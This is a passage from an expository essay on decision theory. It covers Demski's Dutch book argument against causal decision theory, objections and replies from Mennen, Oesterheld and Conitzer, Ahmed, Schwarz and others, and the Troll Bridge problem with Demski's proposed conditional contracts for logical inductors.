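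Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that it shows a fault in the causal theory. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems, but an agent's probabilities change during deliberation in response to the prizes on offer. You can start with the same beliefs in both problems and have different ones by the time you act. In the first problem, you become confident that you will raise your hand, and so that H is true. In the second, you become confident that you will keep it down, and so that H is false.

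Fusco treats facing both problems at once as a new problem, with the payoffs of the two added together. Suppose the small extra sum is $1,000. If the bet on the theory pays $100, keeping your hand down is better whatever the facts, and you should two-box as usual. If it pays $2,000, you have a good reason to raise your hand, and a causal decision theorist can do so and still two-box in ordinary Newcomb problems.

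This is a reasonable defence of someone making a choice, but it is less useful to a market. The traders are not deciding whether to raise a hand, and they have to price claims on both problems at once. Fusco agrees that no single set of probabilities supports both of the causal theorist's choices. The traders must therefore either set a price for the bet on the laws that anyone confident in the theory would consider wrong, or value the acts in the Newcomb problem as a one-boxer would.

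Kment thinks the right method depends on the case. On his view, the agent should use evidential values on the assumption that facts beyond its influence already determine its act, and causal values on the assumption that they don't. It should then average the two, weighting each by how likely it thinks the corresponding assumption is. Suppose an agent in the Newcomb game thinks the two assumptions equally likely, and p is 1/2 on either. One-boxing is worth the average of $10 and $5, which is $7.50, and two-boxing is worth the average of $1 and $6, which is $3.50, so an agent who follows these values one-boxes. The same values are the prices in a market split evenly between the logical and physical hypotheses.

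## The Dutch book argument that counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree

When p is 1/2, a causal decision theorist in the Newcomb game values one-boxing at $5 but agrees that agents who one-box receive $10. The theorist sees no conflict, because the first figure is a counterfactual expectation and the second is a conditional one. Demski argued that an agent who uses both will accept a pair of trades that together lose money whatever it does, so an act's counterfactual expectation should equal its conditional expectation.

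### Two trades around one choice

Demski gave an early version of the argument in 2019, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and a more careful one in 2020. The revised argument applies to any act *a* that the agent might perform and whose two expectations differ:

1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet for 2*d* dollars. If the agent performs *a*, the bet pays U − C(U | *a*) when the conditional expectation is the higher of the two, and C(U | *a*) − U when it is the lower. If the agent does something else, the bet pays nothing.
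2. The agent is not yet choosing an act, so it prices the bet with its ordinary probabilities. The bet is worth the probability of *a* times the gap between the two expectations. That is more than zero, so the bookmaker can set 2*d* below it, and the agent buys.
3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for *d*. The agent can now perform each act with or without selling.
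4. The agent ranks these options by counterfactual expectation. If it performs *a*, it expects U to equal C(U | *a*), so the bet is worth nothing. If it performs another act, the bet is void. Either way, it would rather have *d* dollars.
5. The agent has paid 2*d*, received *d*, and no longer holds a bet.

For one-boxing with p at 1/2, the counterfactual expectation is $5 and the conditional expectation is $10, so the bet pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes. Beforehand, the agent expects to gain $5 on the bet half the time, so it values the bet at $2.50 and pays $2 for it. While choosing, the agent thinks the big box is as likely to be full as empty whichever act it picks. If the agent one-boxed, the bet would be as likely to lose $5 as to gain $5, so the agent prefers the bookmaker's $1.

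| Option at the moment of choice | Counterfactual expectation, less the $2 already paid | What the trades actually bring |
|---|---|---|
| One-box and keep the bet | $3 | Gain of $3 |
| One-box and sell the bet | $4 | Loss of $1 |
| Two-box and keep the bet | $4 | Loss of $2 |
| Two-box and sell the bet | $5 | Loss of $1 |

The agent two-boxes, sells the bet and is $1 poorer than if it had never met the bookmaker. The bookmaker cannot exploit an agent who accepts the logical hypothesis, because that agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for one-boxing are both $10.

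For other values of p, the bet on one-boxing and a matching bet on two-boxing are each worth 10p(1 − p) dollars beforehand. The bookmaker can take up to half of that amount, which is $1.25 when p is 1/2, 45 cents when p is 0.1 and about 5 cents when p is 0.01.

Demski concluded only that the two expectations should agree, and did not present the argument as a case for evidential decision theory. An agent whose expectations agree will not always one-box. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will do, the agent learns nothing new about the box from its act, and two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as well as the higher counterfactual one.

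### Acts the agent knows it will not perform

The agent in the table two-boxes. If it can work this out in advance, p is zero instead of 1/2. The bet on one-boxing is then worthless, and the conditional expectation of one-boxing is undefined. Demski concedes that his argument does not cover acts the agent knows it will not perform. For an agent certain to two-box, the argument shows only that the two expectations of two-boxing must agree, and both are already $1.

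Demski offers several reasons to think that agents are rarely so certain of their next act. A logical inductor does not know all of its own future prices, so it may not know which act it will value most. Some agents occasionally act at random. Others might follow a rule of refusing any act they can prove they will take, which prevents them from ever proving what they will do. Demski also points out that decision theories are supposed to advise everyone, including people who do not follow them. If causal decision theory gives bad advice to an agent who is unsure of its next act, he counts that against the theory, even if a perfect follower would never be unsure.

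Any guaranteed loss counts as a Dutch book, however small, but Demski prefers a standard closer to that of logical induction, which forbids only unlimited losses. He expects the conditional and counterfactual expectations to converge for any easily computed series of acts whose probability stays above some minimum, and suspects that the result extends to acts that grow steadily rarer. For example, suppose the agent has a 1 in *n* chance of one-boxing in round *n* of the Newcomb game. The bookmaker can take up to about $29 over the first thousand rounds, and the total can grow without limit as play continues. But if the chance is 1 in *n*², the bookmaker takes less than $3 in total, even if they play forever, so the agent can keep the two expectations different without breaking the weaker standard.

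Demski also tried to extend the argument to acts with probability zero, assuming they are given a sensible conditional expectation. The bookmaker pays the agent a little to accept a bet that it thinks it will never have to honour, then charges more to cancel it. A causal decision theorist ranks "one-box and pay to cancel" above "one-box and keep the bet". But the agent two-boxes anyway, so the bet is void and the bookmaker cannot make it pay for the cancellation. As Demski says, this is embarrassing for the theory but is not a Dutch book.

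### Bets that change the choice, and acts done by accident

The argument assumes that the side bets do not affect the agent's choice. One reader objected that an agent who buys a bet on one-boxing might become more likely to one-box, which would change the expectations the bookmaker used to set the price. Demski replied that the bookmaker can divide all the sums in the bets by a thousand, so that they matter less than the boxes do. He added that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, and that people bet on elections in which they can vote. He granted that this was not wholly convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to events that the bettor controls, though he did not know what those laws would be.

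Another commenter, Diffractor, had raised a related objection to the early version. An agent can go left, for a utility of 0, or right, for −10. A cosmic ray hitting its circuits lowers its utility by a further 1,000 and is almost the only thing that would ever make it go right. The conditional expectation of going right is therefore about −1,010, while the counterfactual expectation is about −10. It seems the bookmaker must get the agent to go right to profit from this gap, but a bet generous enough to tempt the agent would make going right an ordinary choice and no longer a sign of a cosmic ray.

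Demski replied by making the stakes tiny. If a ray has a one in a million chance of striking, the agent will pay a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays two units if it is hit and goes right. While choosing, it intends to go left, in which case the bet pays nothing, so it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. It loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit, and the bets never have to tempt it to go right.

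But Alex Mennen questioned this answer's assumption that an agent diverted from its choice by a ray has still sold its bet. He considered an agent that explores by performing every act with some small probability, and chooses only what to do the rest of the time. Suppose that such an agent one-boxes by accident in 1 per cent of rounds and otherwise follows its choice to two-box. The bet on one-boxing then pays $9.90 when the agent one-boxes, so it is worth nearly 10 cents. If the agent buys the bet for 8 cents and can sell it back for 4, its best option is "two-box and sell". But it sells only in the rounds when it does two-box, and in those rounds the bet is worthless. When it one-boxes by accident, it still holds the bet and makes $9.82. It loses 4 cents in 99 rounds out of a hundred and gains about 6 cents a round on average.

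Mennen also considered an agent that can decide whether to sell even when it explores. He thought it would keep the bet. C(U | one-box) describes what would happen if the agent chose to one-box, and an agent that one-boxes by accident has no reason to use it.

Demski accepted that this agent avoids the loss, but distinguished the agent's procedure from the advice of causal decision theory. When applied to the act itself, the theory recommends selling in every case, so it recommends a Dutch book even if the agent does not follow its advice. A causal decision theorist can reply that Demski applied the theory to the wrong thing. Another reader suggested treating the output of the agent's deliberation as the act, and a seizure that makes the agent press the wrong button as part of its surroundings. On that description, an agent would not sell its insurance against seizures just because it does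 not plan to have one. This seems right for accidents, so the argument needs another source of uncertainty about the act.

### What the agent knows when it chooses

A natural alternative is that the agent is waiting for news. Mennen argued that the Dutch book then fails for another reason, because the contract mentions a counterfactual expectation without specifying when it applies. Suppose a coin toss just before the choice determines whether a friend will give the agent $2 for one-boxing. The gift makes one-boxing a dollar better than two-boxing even under the physical hypothesis, so the agent will one-box if offered the gift and two-box if not, and p is 1/2 before the toss.

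If the contract uses the present expectation, it pays U − 5, and the agent buys it for $2 as before. When the agent hears of the gift, it knows that it will one-box and that the big box is full. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing has risen to $10, so it values the contract at $5 and refuses to sell. The agent gains $3 if the gift comes and loses $1 if it does not, so the bookmaker no longer has a sure profit.

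If the contract instead uses the expectation that the agent will have when it chooses, the bet pays $10 − $10 = $0 when the agent one-boxes. The agent can foresee this and will not pay $2 for the bet. In general, such a contract has value only if the agent performs an act that it considers inferior at the time, and the agent knows that it will not do so.

Demski replied that the probability in his argument is the one the agent assigns to the act just before deciding. If the agent knows by then what it will do, his argument does not apply to the other acts. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents, such as logical inductors, that have not finished working out their choice and so remain unsure of it until they make it.

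He also denied that choosing counts as learning. The agent considers both one-boxing and two-boxing, and it cannot know that it will do both, so considering an act does not give it the knowledge that would justify a new price. He added that learning something would not excuse the agent anyway. People often buy a ticket, hear some news and sensibly sell the ticket at a loss, but they should not buy it if they know in advance that they will want to sell it at a loss whatever the news.

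Another objection, from a reader, is that causal decision theory guides choices and does not set beliefs. An agent could calculate a counterfactual expectation of $5 for one-boxing, choose on that basis, and still believe throughout that one-boxers get $10. It would then seem to have no reason to price a bet at the moment of choice as if it believed the $5 figure. The reader later saw that responding to the bookmaker's second offer is also a choice. The offer turns two options into four, and an agent that follows causal decision theory must rank all four by their counterfactual expectations.

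### An agent that sees the second offer coming

If the agent knows the bookmaker will return, it can foresee selling for $1 and refuse to pay $2 in the first place. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) credits the philosopher Arif Ahmed with this objection to schemes in which a person pays to undo an earlier purchase.

Demski's early version avoids the problem by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. It uses Death in Damascus, in which Death's appointment book almost always lists the city that the traveller picks. As part of the choice, the traveller can pay 1 unit for a bet that pays 3 if the traveller survives. A traveller who is evenly torn between the cities gives each a counterfactual chance of survival of 1/2, so the bet looks worth 1.5. After choosing, the traveller is sure of meeting Death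 and will accept half a unit for promising to pay 3 on survival. The two promises cancel, and the traveller has lost half a unit. Refusing the first bet in anticipation would not seem to help, because the traveller would accept the second offer anyway.

The same change repairs the Newcomb example. The bookmaker offers $1 for the bet on one-boxing even if the agent does not own it, in which case the agent would be selling it short. An agent that values the bet at nothing while choosing will accept the offer whether or not it already owns the bet.

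| Trades | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes | Average when p is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for $2, later sells for $1 | Loss of $1 | Loss of $1 | Loss of $1 |
| Only sells for $1 | Loss of $4 | Gain of $1 | Loss of $1.50 |

An agent that foresees that it will sell the bet has a reason to buy it first. It accepts a certain loss of $1 to protect itself from a later sale on which it expects to lose $1.50. It could avoid both losses by refusing every offer, but it knows that it will not refuse the last one.

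### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a similar idea that does not require a prior bet on an act. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both the seller and the buyer think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

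A box that the buyer takes therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, for an average of 75 cents. Buying loses 25 cents on average, so an evidential decision theorist declines. A causal decision theorist reasons that the boxes are already filled. The seller cannot have predicted that he would take both, so at least one box contains money, and he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of containing it. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

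So far the buyer loses only on average, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he evaluates that purchase as an outsider would, expecting to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He does this even though he knows he could lose nothing by declining both offers.

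He pays to protect himself from his own later choice, as does the agent who buys Demski's bet. But Demski's bookmaker relies on the agent giving some probability to one-boxing, even though a causal decision theorist in the Newcomb game intends to two-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller relies only on the buyer doing what his theory recommends. They remark that it is hard to construct such a scheme from Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist can foresee an empty box and will not overpay to play. Diffractor had likewise concluded that Demski's early argument exploits problems like Death in Damascus and does not cover every case where the two expectations differ.

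Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several ways to defend the buyer:

- He might be hard to predict. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than guessing. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3 and still profit.
- He might toss a coin that she cannot predict, and so make money on average. But nothing in the ordinary theory requires him to toss it. If the seller can see the coin and empties the boxes when he uses it, the theory tells him to choose without it.
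- He might insist on a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best after he has made it. But he has none. Even declining is evidence that both boxes are full, which makes him want to buy one.
- He might follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but does not help when the seller offers the boxes without the Monday meeting.
- He might use several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. He would then decline both boxes, and he could still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

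The last of these matters for Demski's conclusion because it lets one avoid the seller's trap without giving up two-boxing. Risk aversion may be another way to avoid the trap. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a buyer who cares only about average winnings, and they compare their offer to an example by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which causal decision theory seems to recommend a risky act over a safe one. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025) shows that the theory recommends the risky act only to risk-neutral people. A sufficiently cautious causal decision theorist might therefore buy neither box.

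### Insurance against a wrong prediction

Ahmed gives examples in which a bet follows a Newcomb choice. In "Newcomb Insurance", the small box is empty and the big box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing. After choosing but before anyone opens the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25.

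| Choice and bet | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on inaccuracy | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on inaccuracy | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so after choosing, it bets that the prediction was accurate. Yet whichever act it chose, it always gets $50 less than it would have by choosing the other act and betting that the prediction was inaccurate. Two-boxers say that nobody should choose an act knowing that a particular alternative would have been better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Causal decision theorists violate it for sequences, so he thinks they have no good reason to rely on it in Newcomb's problem.

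Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that people should make the best of what they can control, and that nobody can perform tomorrow's act today. An agent should treat its future acts like those of another person. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma could both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have achieved that alone. Similarly, an agent about to one-box can see that two-boxing and then betting on inaccuracy would pay more, but it knows that it would not make the bet then.

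Nobody is sure to lose money in Newcomb Insurance. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, an agent with several stable choices picks the one with the best prospects. Here, that agent one-boxes, bets on accuracy and collects $125. Ahmed's "Psycho Insurance" can lead to a sure loss, and he calls it a diachronic Dutch book, one whose bets are made at different times. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor foresaw the press and brings $1 if not. Afterwards, the agent can make a bet that wins 50 cents if the prediction was accurate and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent who presses and then bets loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. According to Ahmed, causal decision theory recommends doing both to anyone who thinks the predictor more likely than not foresaw a press.

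Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent's opinion about the prediction should change as the agent deliberates. If the agent leans towards leaving the button alone, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it can then expect to win 50 cents on the bet. Schwarz's version of causal decision theory recommends the best stable choice, which is to leave the button alone, so it avoids the loss. A more permissive version, which allows any stable choice, might still let the agent press.

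Schwarz has doubts about even this, because it depends on what an agent would have believed if they had acted differently. Someone about to press the button must ask whether they would still have bet on accuracy had they left it alone. Similarly, a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the big box is empty can ask whether, had they one-boxed, they would have expected to find the money or would have knowingly taken an empty box. Schwarz finds the second answer defensible. If the same is true of the button, the agent would not have made the bet after leaving the button alone and would have broken even, so pressing is not a stable choice after all.

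A reader's comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives an example that is harder to answer. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box is empty, the next one contains $100, and the one before it contains a bill for $100. After picking A, an agent who gives probability *x* to keeping it values keeping it at 100*x* − 100 dollars and switching at 100*x* − 60. Switching looks $40 better whatever *x* is, so the agent pays $60 for an empty box. It would have lost nothing by keeping whichever box it first picked. Schwarz thinks the agent should not pay if the predictor cannot foresee how it resolves its indecision about the first choice. If the predictor can foresee this, he agrees that causal decision theory requires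 the switch, and calls the case worrying.

### Does losing money over time show irrationality?

Diachronic Dutch books are controversial because the same method also seems to justify false principles. Bas van Fraassen used one to defend the Reflection principle, which says that if you suppose your future confidence in a claim will be some number, your present confidence in the claim on that supposition should be the same number. Most philosophers reject Reflection because you may know that misleading evidence will distort your future opinions.

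In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla objects to what van Fraassen counts as a sure loss. Van Fraassen's bookmaker makes the final offer only if the agent's new confidence has reached a certain number, so the bookmaker has to know that confidence without error. If the bookmaker misjudges it, the final bet never takes place and the agent can come out ahead. Rescorla argues that a loss is sure only if the agent regards it as guaranteed. Someone who bets that the evening star is not the morning star loses in every possible situation, since both are Venus, but has not been foolish if they did not know this. Rescorla leaves open whether the diachronic Dutch book for updating by conditional probability succeeds.

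Demski's bookmaker needs less information than van Fraassen's. It must know the agent's two expectations and the probability of the act well enough to set the prices, but it makes the second offer in every case, so it doesn't need to know which act the agent will perform. Its estimates can also be somewhat off, because with the figures above, the agent sells the bet as long as its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is below $6 at the moment of choice. An agent that understands the arrangement can foresee the loss, as Rescorla's standard requires.

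However, an agent that foresees the loss should then be able to avoid it, and in the repaired version it fails to do so only because it distrusts its own later choice. How much this counts against the agent depends on how it should regard its later self. If Schwarz is right that an agent's future act is like another person's, paying $1 to limit the damage is as sensible as insuring against another person's mistakes. In an older post, Schwarz described a game in which pairs of causal decision theorists who buy an attractive side bet always lose $5, and he still thought they chose correctly.

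Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a change of view over time is sometimes reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes a prediction, but would two-box afterwards. The theorist can explain the change, because a commitment affects the contents of the box only if it comes before the prediction. Evidential decision theorists also change their minds if both boxes are transparent, because their act is no longer evidence about the contents once they have seen them. In the Adversarial Offer, however, the prediction is already complete on Monday, and the buyer learns nothing before Tuesday. His valuation changes only because the purchase has become his present choice. Demski's agent changes its valuation for the same reason, and this seems a stronger objection to the agent than the dollar it loses.

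Evidential decision theorists can also predictably do worse than causal decision theorists. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes such a problem, which involves several choices over time, and remarks that almost any pair of theories has cases favouring each side. A predictable loss is therefore a reason to look for a fault in how an agent values its acts, but it does not by itself show that the counterfactual expectation should change rather than the conditional one.

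### What follows for a claim on the unchosen act

Neither of Demski's trades is a bet on what an unchosen act would have brought. His bet pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes, the same net result as paying $5 for a bet on one-boxing that is refunded if the agent two-boxes. In effect, the agent pays a $2 fee for the right to make a conditional bet at half its fair price. As with other refunded bets, believers in the two hypotheses have nothing to dispute.

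The argument also cannot apply once the choice is over, because two-boxing has a probability of zero after the agent one-boxes. At most, the argument requires the agent to value two-boxing at $1 before choosing. Whether a claim on two-boxing should later pay $1 or $11 is a separate question.

Arntzenius's premise that today's value should equal the average of the expected later ones would connect the two. Let *x* be the price of the claim on two-boxing after the agent one-boxes. After the agent two-boxes, the price is $1. The price before the choice is then

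p*x* + (1 − p) × 1

If this has to equal $1 and p is above zero, *x* must also be $1. The physical hypothesis makes *x* equal to $11, which gives an earlier price of 1 + 10p dollars, the figure Demski's bookmaker exploits. Anyone who accepts both the Dutch book argument and the averaging premise must therefore reject the $11 that Demski's own market pays.

A causal decision theorist can accept the averaging premise and reject the Dutch book argument, keeping the figures of $6 before and $11 afterwards. Traders in open claims cannot force the theorist to give up these figures, because those who bet on the logical hypothesis only break even. The bookmaker, by contrast, profits because its bet is void if the agent does not perform the act.

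## Demski's proposed repairs and the Troll Bridge problem

Refunded bets would give Demski most of what he wants. In the Newcomb game they reward traders who accept the logical hypothesis, and their fair prices are the conditional expectations that his Dutch book argument supports. But he does not simply adopt them, because an agent that chooses by the ratio formula can reject a good act after proving something about its own reasoning. His main example is the Troll Bridge problem.

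### Crossing for a good reason

*Troll Bridge*, whose results Demski credits to Eisenstat, describes an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10.

The agent picks the act with the higher conditional expectation. It also respects logic, giving probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. The ratio formula is undefined for an act with probability zero, so the agent also follows what Demski calls a chicken rule. It crosses if crossing has probability zero, and stays if staying has probability zero. A proof that the agent will not cross would make it cross, so an agent with consistent logic never finds such a proof. But the agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent, by Gödel's result.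 The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

One would expect the agent to weigh the risk. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its logic is faulty and the chicken rule will send it across, crossing is still worth about 9.98. But a result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, leads it to another conclusion. The theorem applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10. The agent reasons as follows:

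1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better.
4. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

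The agent is now certain that crossing brings −10, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, and no matter how unlikely it thought a fault in its logic was. Demski finds this frustrating because it seems that the agent could just cross and get the 10.

In an earlier version, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent. Demski does not blame that agent for not crossing, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, because this treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

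Demski believes the argument also works for agents that have not found every proof, as long as they respect the proofs they find and eventually find this one. One reader objected that an agent that has not yet found a proof of S might cross because it expects to gain 10, so the third step fails. The reader added that if "provable" means only that the agent's own search would find the proof, the search covers finitely many statements, and Löb's theorem does not apply to a system that weak.

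### Is the puzzle fair?

An agent may fail to learn from experience that the bridge is safe, because if it sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor that explores this way may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the argument above and stop crossing.

A commenter on the post thought the reasoning was reasonable, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. If such an agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should expect an explosion.

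Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. The player's mistake is to treat the move as a sign of incompetence before working out where it leads. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a move can be evidence of further mistakes if there is independent reason to think it bad. His objection applies when the move looks bad only because of the mistakes it supposedly predicts. He thought that the agent that acts only on proofs might have a defence, but that the agent that weighs probabilities does not, because it has no prior reason to be certain that crossing is foolish.

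Another reader suspected that the proof illegitimately relies on contradictory assumptions. Demski answered that logic allows any assumption, and that an absurd one is normally harmless because its consequences hold only under that assumption. Löb's theorem allows the absurd conclusion to be proved without the assumption, so anyone who doubts the argument should examine the use of that theorem.

A third objection concerned the word "dumb". If it means crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, the same argument keeps every agent off the bridge, including agents that rely on counterfactuals. Demski thought this definition begged the question, since it assumes that such proofs should decide what to do. He wanted the troll to apply a standard that supporters of the agent's own decision theory would accept.

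Demski also considers Troll Bridge more serious than a merely hostile environment, because the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, although it seems to have a way out. In a hostile environment, a troll that punishes every experiment can stop a simple trial-and-error learner from discovering that the bridge is safe, but a learner that starts out optimistic will cross. If the troll punishes optimists as well, no agent can get across, and none is at fault for not crossing.

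### Equal in fact, but not in every supposition

The argument would fail if the agent were less strictly required to make its beliefs fit what it has proved. Demski regards this repair as unprincipled, because every other consideration favours the requirement. An agent using permissive CDT also crosses the bridge, since its counterfactuals need not follow its proofs, but the bookmaker can exploit it.

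*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore proposes a "restrictive" theory, under which counterfactual and conditional expectations should approach each other as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. They need not always be equal. Most importantly, a proof that crossing leads to −10 must not force the agent to lower its counterfactual expectation of crossing.

Demski illustrates the idea with an agent whose two expectations happen to agree:

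| | Counterfactual expectation of crossing | Conditional expectation of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual beliefs | 10 | 10 |
| On the supposition that S is provable | 10 | −10 |

This agent chooses by the first column. At the third step of the argument, it may therefore have crossed because it expected to gain 10, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. One can no longer conclude that S is true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof of S, the conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations never differ, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

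A troll could try to punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would blow up the bridge under everyone who does not follow evidential decision theory. Evidential agents refuse to cross anyway, so obviously nobody should cross, and there would be no puzzle.

The illustration needs the two expectations to agree, but only assumes that they do. To explain how they might come to agree, Demski told Bunthut that a lasting gap between them would give a patient agent a reason to experiment. If the agent did not fear disasters, it would keep crossing the bridge, and both expectations would settle on the payoff it received. This works for payoffs that the agent can observe. In the Newcomb game, however, experiments do not change the $11 that believers in the physical hypothesis assign to the two-boxing that did not happen, so the theory needs more than a willingness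 to experiment.

### Adding axioms

Demski's first option is to keep open counterfactual bets and place more constraints on them. He does not propose any new axioms, but they would have to let the market learn the logical hypothesis in the Newcomb game and let the agent cross the bridge.

The two requirements are in tension. An axiom that always set the counterfactual expectation equal to the conditional one would give $10 and $1 in the Newcomb game, but it would also bring the −10 into the agent's choice at the bridge. So would an axiom that whatever provably follows from an act would happen if the agent performed it. But weak axioms may leave the Newcomb market unchanged, with the logical trader only breaking even. A useful addition would have to stop the claim on two-boxing from rising to $11 after the agent one-boxes, or make the physical traders pay for the rise, without tying counterfactuals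 to proofs.

### A contract that comes in one piece

The second option is to try to make refunded bets, which already reward the logical trader, less sensitive to proofs. An example with invented prices shows why the usual construction fails. Suppose the market gives crossing a probability of 20 per cent, and gives the bridge a 95 per cent chance of holding if the agent crosses. One share of "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" costs 19 cents, and 0.95 shares of "the agent stays" cost 76 cents. Together they make a conditional bet that costs 95 cents.

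Once a proof of S appears, the 19-cent share can never pay, so its price falls to zero. The conditional probability that the bridge holds falls from 0.19/0.20 to 0/0.20, and an agent that relies on these prices does not cross.

Demski suggests a "basic" conditional contract, which traders can buy or sell only as a whole. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, returns the purchase price if the agent stays, and pays nothing if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. These payments are the same as before, but the $1 payment has no separate price within the contract that a proof could reduce to zero.

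Suppose the contract still costs 95 cents after the proof appears, and a trader who trusts the proof sells one. The trader can hedge by buying 0.95 ordinary shares of "the agent stays" for 76 cents.

| Result | Sells the contract | Sells the contract and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | No gain | Gain of 19 cents |
| Agent crosses, bridge explodes | Gain of 95 cents | Gain of 19 cents |
| Agent crosses, bridge holds (ruled out by the proof) | Loss of 5 cents | Loss of 81 cents |

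Without the hedge, the trader makes money only if the agent crosses. Demski relies on the fact that traders who try to correct the price can exploit the market only when the condition comes true. At Troll Bridge the agent does not cross, so they cannot exploit it.

The last column shows the contract's drawback. If the proof is right, the hedged trader gains 19 cents whatever the agent does, by the same kind of Dutch book that supports the ratio formula. Selling the contract in one piece does not prevent this as long as ordinary shares in "the agent stays" remain on sale. But the sure gain is 95 per cent of the price of a share in "the agent crosses", so it falls to about a cent when the probability of crossing is 1 per cent, and towards nothing as the market learns that the agent always stays. If the agent does cross and the bridge holds, a sound system cannot contain the proof. The contract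 therefore differs from the ratio formula for long only in suppositions, as the restrictive theory requires.

The market's budget rule may cause another problem. The seller of the contract cannot lose in any world consistent with the proof, so under the original rule for logical inductors, even small traders could still sell enough to push the contract's price to zero. Demski's contract therefore seems to need a different rule, perhaps one like the modified rule in *Passing Troll Bridge*.

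Demski calls the proposal a radical rejection of the ratio formula. Philosophers who deny that the formula defines conditional probability usually want to allow for conditions with probability zero, and they still accept the formula when the condition has a positive probability. Demski's contract could depart from the formula even when crossing has a probability of 20 per cent. He admitted to Bunthut that the idea "sounds like a huge hack". He also thought someone might already have devised a contract of this kind for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it. He suspected that it had responded to proofs anyway.

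### Why every act still needs a chance

The new contract refunds its buyers when the agent stays, so it still has the weakness that Garrabrant found in ordinary conditional bets. Demski expects the agent will still need a chicken rule to give every act some chance of being performed. A theory with basic counterfactuals does not need one, because an open claim has a price even when the agent is certain not to perform the act.

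This appears to bring back the rule that caused the trouble at the bridge, but Demski thinks the argument still fails. The agent reasons that it might have crossed either because of the chicken rule or because the contract price made crossing look better. At a price of 95 cents, crossing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the agent may well have crossed for a good reason. The proof of S must rule out this possibility, which it cannot do unless proofs control the contract's price.

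### A troll for any system

Bunthut was not convinced that separating counterfactuals from proofs would be enough. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system X instead of Peano arithmetic. The original troll, who checks whether arithmetic is consistent, is then harmless. But another troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent.

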